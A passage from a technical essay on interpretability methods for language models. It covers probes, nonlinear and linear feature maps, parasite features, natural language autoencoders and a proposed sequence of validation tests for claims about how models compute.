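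Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A strong probe may learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the network. Sutter and colleagues describe several remedies proposed in 2019 and 2020. Hewitt and Liang controlled for how much a probe could memorize, Pimentel and colleagues reported accuracy together with complexity, and Voita and Titov measured how compactly the labels could be described using a probe. None of this settled how complex a probe should be. Interventions seemed to avoid this problem because they test what a network uses, but if an intervention is made through a powerful map, the map may also compute the property instead of finding it in the network.

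### How far this applies to sparse dictionaries

An alignment search is supervised, since it starts with an algorithm and adjusts the map until the network's outputs agree with that algorithm. Training a dictionary only to reconstruct activations uses neither the algorithm nor the outputs, so nothing in the training favors a computation the researcher chose. Once trained, the dictionary is also a fixed map that can fail a causal test. The results on untrained networks therefore don't imply that a nonlinear dictionary will pass every test.

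However, in the example with $a$ and $b$, training the dictionary only for reconstruction and sparsity was enough to produce a misleading latent. With a general nonlinear decoder, many other sets of latents would fit equally well. Someone can also reintroduce supervision later by searching thousands of latents for a few that pass a causal test, or by adding the model's predictions to the training loss.

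Better scores from nonlinear maps are hard to interpret, as a benchmark comparison shows. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two nonlinear versions of distributed alignment search. One passes the features through a tanh function during training, and the other puts a small multilayer network before it. The table shows interchange accuracy on RAVEL for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, for interventions meant to change one attribute of a city.

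| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Learned selection of SAE latents | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| With tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| With multilayer network and tanh | 83 | 70 | 72 |

The nonlinear versions scored 8 to 12 points higher than the standard method, but the multilayer network brought no gain beyond the tanh's. It helped slightly on a multiple-choice task, where it scored 81 on the variable for the answer's position, against 77 for the standard method. The gains could come from finding the model's variables more accurately or from computing them in the featurizer itself. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues call for more controls to distinguish these explanations, and an obvious one would be to run the same methods on an untrained Llama. The SAE's lower scores are also hard to interpret, because only the selection of its latents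 was fitted to the task.

### Linear maps can mislead too

The problem remains even when the map is restricted to linear functions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that steers the output, into something that looks like one causal variable.

Suppose an activation is $(g, s)$, where $g$ is $-1$ for a masculine subject and $1$ for a feminine one. The rest of the model does not use $g$ and predicts a plural verb if $s$ is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular and have $s = -0.5$. Suppose we then rotate the axes by 45° and treat $u = (g + s)/\sqrt2$ as the proposed variable, with $w = (g - s)/\sqrt2$ as the other coordinate. Copying $u$ from the woman's activation, $(1, -0.5)$, into the man's, $(-1, -0.5)$, gives $(0, 0.5)$, and the model switches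 to a plural verb. Copying in the other direction leaves the verb singular. The subject's gender therefore appears to control whether the verb is plural, although the model does not use gender to choose the verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that suitable invertible linear maps exist whenever a model has both kinds of direction and the inputs form sufficiently tight, well-separated groups. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. In Pythia-1B, they found a map that made the subject's gender control the verb's number. The map was a rotation followed by a general linear function of two coordinates.

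They also studied the variable for carrying a one in two-digit addition, which had been proposed in a published benchmark as a plausible part of the computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying "no carry" into the sum of 27 and 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not align this variable reliably, but the slightly more flexible map did. Removing the two dimensions identified with that map lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Models can compensate for missing parts, so this does not prove that the two dimensions are unused, but it is strong evidence against the variable being part of the computation.

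Activations for sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the two-dimensional space, while the output changed along the other. Pythia-1B does use the grammatical number of the subject, and for that feature, activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues speculate that SAEs could learn similar latents. An SAE latent can detect one direction and write another, because its encoder row and atom need not match. Training for reconstruction discourages this, since an atom usually lowers the error only if it resembles something present when the latent is active. But if two properties often occur together in the training text, one atom could combine both.

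Another limitation is that SAE latents can get similar interpretability scores whether the underlying model is trained or random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found this when they trained top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with randomized weights. They sampled 100 latents per SAE and scored their automatic descriptions by fuzzing. Scores were much lower for a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so that the token had no consistent representation.

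The latents could still be real, since a random network can preserve information about its input and an SAE may correctly find a latent for a particular word. But a good description of such a latent reveals nothing about what the model learned. Heap and colleagues found a difference the scores did not capture: latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in randomized models stayed tied to one token or a few. Interpretability scores that reward simple latents can therefore hide the difference between a trained model and a random one.

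### Natural language autoencoders

The most extreme nonlinear dictionaries use language models as their encoder and decoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced latents with ordinary English. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has an activation verbalizer, which turns an activation into a short description, and an activation reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation. The two are trained together, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions become more informative during training.

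*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the training in more detail. Both parts start as copies of the model under study and learn from Claude's summaries of the preceding text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its earlier style, because the reconstruction objective does not require readable text. NLAs for three Claude models explained about 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

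Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presented the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. If a false sentence leads the reconstructor to the right vector, training rewards it as much as a true one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their case studies with other methods, including interventions. At a point where Claude was planning a rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can produce an effective steering vector. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, since a vector carrying the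 idea of a mouse might have the same effect even if Claude had not been planning to write "rabbit".

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measuring whether reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. The reconstruction score therefore seems to depend on the general topic, while many of the specific facts are largely absent from the activation.

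Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose true content was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording helped reconstruction. Dingeto tested for this by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's outputs. Among claims that carried a code, the share that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected it. Dingeto proposes training the target model so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations, but this changes the model and so does not help explain an existing one.

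NLAs can nonetheless be useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. This shows that the descriptions can reveal information that the model does not report when asked. But the verbalizer is a fine-tuned copy of the same model, so it could have made some of the inferences itself. Fine-tuning another copy to describe the text directly would help distinguish between the two explanations.

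Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 training steps, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the techniques behind mathematical answers. They point out that a verbalizer could satisfy the objective by repeating the original text. Training a reconstructor on a short piece of the preceding text is one way to measure how much of the score can be achieved without describing the model's processing.

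### What counts as an explanation

One response to the dilemma is to allow only maps that people can analyze. With a linear, additive or low-rank quadratic dictionary, a researcher can read from the weights much of what each latent depends on or contributes, so a long calculation inside the dictionary would be hard to miss. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. But a simple map may split up a curved feature, and parasite features show that a map can be easy to read and still connect the wrong things.

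Another response is to make weaker claims about the dictionary. Abraham's *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* accepts that dense layers obscure how latents relate to the model's earlier and later mechanisms. People can still examine when a latent is active and check whether a description predicts it. This is reasonable if the aim is to find patterns in text or flag certain inputs. However, latents from a random network can also have good descriptions, so a good description is not evidence about how the model works. A dictionary used to flag inputs should also be compared with a classifier that reads the text directly.

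A more permissive view would count any map whose latents pass causal tests as an explanation of the model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept part of this view. They compare the theorem to Putnam and Searle's argument that almost any physical system implements any computation if we may choose the mapping freely. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under a complicated map, because the map lets someone control the network through the algorithm's variables, but they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation.

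Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases or after further training. They expect such predictions to succeed when the map uses variables native to the system and to fail when the map is too foreign to it. They cite experiments in which variables found by linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

The example with $a$ and $b$ supports this requirement. Its dictionary is perfect as long as both entries are 0 or 1. If a new input has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the encoder gives $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = 0.5$, and the decoder returns $a = 0$, although the model would still output 1. This input reveals a mistake that interventions on familiar inputs could not. Predicting new cases is therefore a better standard for claims about how a model computes something than passing a fixed set of interventions. A decoder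 that people can analyze makes it easier to find the cases worth testing.

### A sequence of tests

1. **Repeat the analysis on an untrained model.** Randomize the weights but keep their original scale, as Heap and colleagues did, and train the same dictionary with the same settings. Then look for the same latents and run the same causal tests. If the results are as good as on the trained model, they reflect the input text or the dictionary's own flexibility. Use several measures, because interpretability scores can be similar when the latents are quite different. Cross-entropy recovered is not informative here, since an untrained model predicts badly with or without the reconstruction.

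2. **Vary the complexity of the dictionary.** Start with a linear encoder and decoder, then increase the depth and width of each separately. Plot the causal scores for both the trained and the untrained model. If possible, include checkpoints from before and after the model learned the task. A result is more convincing if a small dictionary achieves it only once the model has the ability. If success requires a dictionary large enough to succeed on the untrained model too, it says little. The sweep does not provide an exact cut-off, so report the whole curve.

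3. **Intervene on cases that the dictionary has not seen.** New pairings of familiar inputs are not enough. Hold out whole names, topics and phrasings, as well as unusual values of the feature. Choose the latents and the size of each change before looking at these cases. Include interventions that should have no effect, because a method that changes the output everywhere can otherwise look successful. If the dictionary was trained only to reconstruct, also check that nobody selected its latents using the test cases.

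4. **Compare independent runs.** Train the dictionary with several seeds and test whether an intervention found in one run has the same effect in another. Individual latents may differ even when the runs agree on a larger subspace, as they did in bilinear autoencoders. Zaghw and colleagues fitted maps between matching groups of latents in separately trained additive autoencoders and used them to transfer interventions, with roughly the same effects. Their theorem explains why the groups must stay separate. Changing coordinates within a group preserves every causal account built on those groups, while mixing groups breaks at least one.

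5. **Examine what the decoder computes.** Freeze the latents and fit a new linear decoder to them. In the example with $a$ and $b$, it would recover $b$ exactly but only 64% of the variance in $a$, and it would give the "differ" latent no weight. A large drop can also come from a genuinely curved feature, so follow it with tests on the activation itself. If changing $b$ directly has no effect on the output but changing its latent does, the decoder has created the dependence. For a proposed variable, also remove the directions it uses and check whether the model loses the matching ability. Plot where natural inputs lie relative to the regions that produce each output, since inputs outside their expected regions may indicate a parasite feature. With an NLA, change individual claims in the description and replace the reconstructor with an independently trained one.
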